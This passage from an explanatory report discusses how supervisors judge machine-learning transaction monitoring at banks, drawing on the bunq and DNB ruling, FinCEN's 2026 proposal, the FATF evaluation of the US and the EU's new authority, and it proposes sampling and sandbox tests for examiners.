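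Sometimes one customer's case exposes a fault in the whole system. In 2021 an English court fined NatWest £264.8 million for failing to monitor a single corporate customer (Turksen, Benson and Adamyk, 2024, *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said that the bank's system had recorded some cash deposits as cheques, which carry less risk. Because that error affected many other customers, the case was strong evidence about the system, regardless of the amount of money involved.

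### Why banks and supervisors distrust complicated models

Many bankers expect examiners to be less discerning. Turksen and colleagues interviewed 12 people in September and October 2022: seven managers at large Ukrainian banks, two employees of Ukraine's central bank, and three managers at software companies in Estonia, Poland and Ukraine. According to the study, the interviewees shared an understanding that, for money laundering, "it is a fine if the system misses any risky payment".

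If bankers believe this, they have reason to avoid any system with a stated rate of misses, even though their rules miss cases too. The banks in the study mostly monitored payments with rules and simple methods such as logistic regression. Another reason they gave was that laws changed often and their own staff could quickly adjust a simple system. After Russia's invasion, the list of sanctioned people changed every week. One large bank released new monitoring rules at least every two weeks.

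The study aims to explain what keeps supervisors from trusting AI, but only two of its 12 respondents worked for a supervisor. The central bankers saw value in machine learning and used it themselves. One worried about bias and inaccurate results, and wanted banks to have strong governance and thorough testing. Central bankers usually reason in terms of cause and effect, and complex models were also hard to explain that way.

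The findings on the importance of explainability conflict. All the experts interviewed agreed that a monitoring model should be as explainable as possible, because an employee has to act on its output. But when respondents ranked their priorities, they put accuracy near the top and both explainability and human control among the ten least important. They may have taken explainability for granted, or they may value it less than they say. The charts of these rankings also label the respondents differently from the sample description, so it is unclear whose priorities they show.

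Twelve wartime interviews cannot establish what supervisors in general think. But the fear of being fined for any single miss plausibly exists elsewhere, and a supervisor could reduce it with little effort by publishing how it judges misses.

### bunq and the Dutch central bank

A Dutch dispute tested whether a supervisor can object to a data-driven method in itself. The Dutch anti-money-laundering act sets open standards, which specify what a bank must achieve but let it choose how. The bank bunq used AI for customer checks and transaction monitoring. The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), concluded that this was inadequate and instructed bunq to follow DNB's own line of conduct. bunq went to court, and the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled on the case in 2022.

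Before it accepts a customer, a Dutch bank has to establish what the customer wants the account for. Holland FinTech's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* describes how bunq did this without asking each retail customer. The bank analysed its data and found a large group of similar customers who used their accounts in ordinary ways and carried a low risk of laundering. It assumed that a new customer would fit this "regular user profile", kept checking whether the customer's behaviour still fitted, and asked questions when it did not. In effect, bunq started from a base rate and revised it as evidence came in.

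DNB objected that bunq learned the purpose of an account only after monitoring its payments, when the law required bunq to learn it beforehand. The tribunal disagreed, holding that a reasoned assumption could be enough to assess a customer's risk and that the act does not prescribe how banks must carry out their checks. For the same reason, bunq could update the files of existing corporate customers from information it already had, without questioning them again.

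According to Holland FinTech, the tribunal also found for bunq on transaction monitoring, but not on every point in the case. The reasoning on customer profiles concerns which methods the law permits, not whether bunq's profiles were accurate, whether its monitoring missed acceptably few cases or whether another bank could safely copy its approach.

After this ruling, a supervisor that doubts such a method needs evidence of its results. For example, DNB could pick 400 customers with the regular profile and have the bank ask them the questions it had skipped. If the answers change two customers' risk ratings, the assumption is probably wrong for less than 2% of the group. If they change 60 ratings, it is wrong for about 15%, and DNB would have a much stronger case than it had in 2022.

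News broke in 2025 that DNB had fined bunq €2.6 million for anti-money-laundering failings. Felix read the 74-page decision in translation and reported in an opinion article, *Why Bunq’s €2.6M fine casts doubt over AI transaction monitoring*, that bunq planned to appeal, so the fine may not be final.

A fine of this kind does not by itself cast doubt on AI. A bank can break the law because its model never flagged a customer, because staff ignored an alert, or because they reported it too late. Only the first is a weakness of the model, and banks that use rules also make the other two mistakes. The fine is also consistent with the 2022 ruling, because a bank can use a lawful method badly.

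### What DNB tells banks to do

DNB was open to new technology in principle. Its 2019 principles for AI in finance cover soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency. Turksen and colleagues note that DNB expected AI to bring changes ranging from "doing the same thing better" to "doing something radically different". In its 2022 report, *From Recovery to Balance*, DNB urged banks to concentrate on higher risks and encouraged them to use technology such as machine learning to do so.

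DNB wrote its 2017 guidance on transaction monitoring with business rules in mind, but much of it also applies to models. DNB expects a bank to derive its rules from its own risk assessment and to test them periodically. A bank that uses a model can meet the same expectations by linking the model's features to crimes and sampling below the model's cut-off score.

This guidance does not settle the hardest question, which is what rate of missed cases is acceptable. A single national figure would be a mistake, because banks have different customers and nobody can measure recall precisely. DNB could instead publish worked examples of one cut-off that it considered well justified and one that it rejected, which would teach banks more than another general principle.

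### The US proposals to judge programmes by effectiveness

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed changing how US supervisors judge a bank's whole anti-money-laundering programme. Under the proposal, banks would direct more of their effort to higher-risk customers. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, enforcement would focus on banks that fail to establish an effective programme. A bank that has established one but fails to maintain it would face enforcement or significant supervisory action only for a "significant or systemic failure".

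According to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, that phrase could include processes that leave higher risks inadequately covered, or data problems that materially weaken the bank's defences. Minor deficiencies would not automatically count. The invented bank's failure to catch the florist would therefore probably not count, but recording cash deposits as cheques could.

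Under the proposal, examiners and auditors should also not substitute their "subjective judgment" for a bank's reasonably designed programme, according to Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*. The law firm Pillsbury adds that FinCEN wants to support the use of AI and reduce banks' fear of enforcement when they try it. Other supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of enforcement actions so that it could review them.

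Three other federal agencies joined the April proposal, and the Federal Reserve published a matching one in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In late October, the firm still described both as proposals. FinCEN suggested giving banks 12 months to comply after a final rule, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

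### Smarter supervision or weaker supervision

Supporters of the change can point out that the checklist examination failed the invented bank for improving its monitoring. An examiner who must show a significant failure will have less reason to list 45 missing alerts and more reason to look for a crime that the bank hardly detects. The change may also be smaller than FinCEN's language suggests. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) expects the rule largely to confirm what banks with mature, risk-based programmes already do, and notes that examiners would still assess whether a bank uses its resources in line with its risks.

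The best reason to fear weaker supervision is that the proposal protects banks most when they are maintaining a programme rather than establishing one. Much of what goes wrong with a model goes wrong after launch, because of drift. A bank could install a well-tested model and stop sampling, and the model could lose half its recall before anyone could show a systemic failure.

Whether this happens depends on how supervisors read "systemic". A cut-off applies to every customer, so the cases it misses are not isolated errors by individual analysts. If a bank knows its cut-off excludes a high-yield group and doesn't change the cut-off, the failure seems systemic in the ordinary sense of the word. On this reading, failures as extensive as those behind the Bank of America penalties would still count as systemic. If supervisors instead require proof of large losses or a long list of missed criminals,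 they will act years too late.

The ban on subjective judgement is easier to reconcile with good examinations. An examiner who demands a lower cut-off out of general unease is substituting one opinion for another, but one who shows that the bank's own sample contradicts its cost estimates has evidence. The proposal could therefore push examiners towards such evidence, provided they can still obtain the data and draw samples themselves.

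Enforcement could increase if other authorities have to share their plans with FinCEN, because FinCEN may then add its own penalties more often. FinCEN concluded only two anti-money-laundering actions in 2025, while other authorities concluded about 35, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*.

But US supervision is also narrowing more generally. In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised a rule that directs examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Undetected laundering seldom threatens a bank's solvency, so if examiners applied this focus to monitoring, they could neglect failures that mainly harm people outside the bank. Meizlish (2026) argues in *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion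 Fine* that protecting the US financial system requires confronting its role as a major hub for illicit finance.

### What the Financial Action Task Force found

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, published its evaluation of the US on 1 December 2026. The evaluation uses two sets of grades, which resemble the two examinations of the invented bank. One set grades whether a country's laws and institutions meet 40 recommendations, and the other grades how well its system achieves 11 outcomes.

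Pycraft (2026) reports in *FATF US evaluation 2026* that the US met or largely met 30 of the recommendations and was highly or substantially effective on nine outcomes. FATF listed supervision of the core financial sector among the strengths. It gave low grades for transparency about who owns companies and for supervision outside the financial sector, where lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive obligations. The US must now report back more intensively and complete a list of actions within three years.

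Both sides of the American dispute can use this FATF report. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) repeats FATF's description of the system as otherwise "mature and highly capable". Appel (2026) gives the findings a much harsher headline, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*.

FATF (2026) cannot show whether the proposed programme rule would help, because it assessed the US as it stood during a visit in March, before FinCEN announced the proposal. A good grade for bank supervision shows that the existing approach had strengths, which is a reason to change it carefully, but the grade does not measure how many cases banks' monitoring systems miss.

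Gaps in ownership reporting affect those systems. The US originally intended 32 million companies to report their owners, but after it exempted domestic companies, FATF estimated that about 11,667 foreign companies a year would report. Without ownership records, a model can treat four companies owned by the same person as unrelated. Banks collect some ownership information, but they have fewer ways to check it. Examiners should allow for this when a system misses a network of companies, because better software would not supply the missing records.

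### What the EU's new authority will expect

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) should make examinations more alike across Europe. From 2028 it is due to directly supervise about 40 large financial institutions, chosen because they are high-risk and operate in several countries. Joint teams of AMLA staff and national supervisors will examine them. National authorities will continue to supervise the rest, and AMLA will check how consistently they do it.

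From July 2027, the new EU regulation requires banks to monitor whether a customer's transactions fit what the bank knows about the customer, the customer's business and the risk involved. Since AMLA's draft guidelines tie monitoring to a bank's own risk assessment, a bank that uses a model will need to show how its features and cut-offs follow from that assessment. If the bank rates trade-based laundering as a high risk but no feature measures it, the bank will have trouble defending the model, even if its overall precision is high.

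EU examiners will also have to check that people are meaningfully involved in decisions about customers, as Article 76 requires. They will need to cooperate with data-protection authorities, because a weak human review could break both anti-money-laundering and data-protection rules.

Supervisors will use risk scores themselves. A common EU method will rate each institution's risk from data about its business and an assessment of its controls, and national authorities will use the ratings to plan their work. They will seldom visit institutions rated low-risk, so, like banks, they will rarely find out which of those ratings were wrong. They should examine a few of these institutions at random, as a bank samples customers below its cut-off.

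### Training examiners and testing systems together

An outcome examination needs data scientists to rerun the model and recalculate the estimates, and experienced investigators to judge the files. The data scientists may not recognise a suspicious customer, and the investigators may conclude too much from three files. Each group needs enough of the other's training to notice when a conclusion does not follow. The exercise in which analysts sort 100 customers into a table would suit examiners equally well.

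Supervisors need these skills more urgently than better software. If a bank records cash as cheques, an examiner can find the error by comparing the cash its branches counted with the cash its monitoring system received. This comparison doesn't require the sophisticated AI that Turksen and colleagues suggest Britain's regulator could have used to detect NatWest's weak systems much earlier.

Outcome examinations also leave more room for disagreement than checklists, so supervisors should measure that disagreement. Suppose two examiners each judge the same 100 missed cases, and each calls 20 of them failures of the system. They agree on 80 of the 100, but they would have agreed on about 68 if each had picked 20 cases at random. Only ten of the failures they chose are the same, so each examiner would accept half of the cases the other criticised, and a bank's result would depend heavily on which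 examiner it got.

The supervisor can reduce such differences by having examiners grade the same old files separately and then discuss where they disagreed. It can also publish some of these files, with names removed and the reasons for each grade included, so that banks know what to expect. In the US, the AI framework that the OCC gave its examiners in November 2026 could serve as a starting point, though examiners may still apply it differently.

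Supervisors and banks can also share a test environment, often called a sandbox, to try out a system without affecting real customers. The Bank for International Settlements used synthetic data in Project Aurora, published in 2023, to compare ways of finding laundering networks. For a single bank, a supervisor could create 50 fictitious customers for each of six crimes and have the bank's stored model score them. If the model flagged 45 of the 50 who structured cash deposits but only four of the 50 who committed tax fraud through trading companies, the examiner would know to investigate how the model handles that kind of tax fraud.

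These figures would not estimate real recall, because invented launderers may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Banks could also tune their models to the test, so the supervisor should create new customers each year and keep some secret. The same environment could hold a bank's historical data. An examiner could then repeat the comparison of old and new systems without requiring a parallel run, which banks object to.

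Banks will bring their weakest models to a shared test only if they know how the supervisor will use the results. The terms of the test could give a bank a fixed period to correct a weakness before the supervisor considers a penalty, unless the bank already knew about the weakness. They should also state that a good result does not mean the supervisor has approved the model, since a model that passes in March may have drifted by December.
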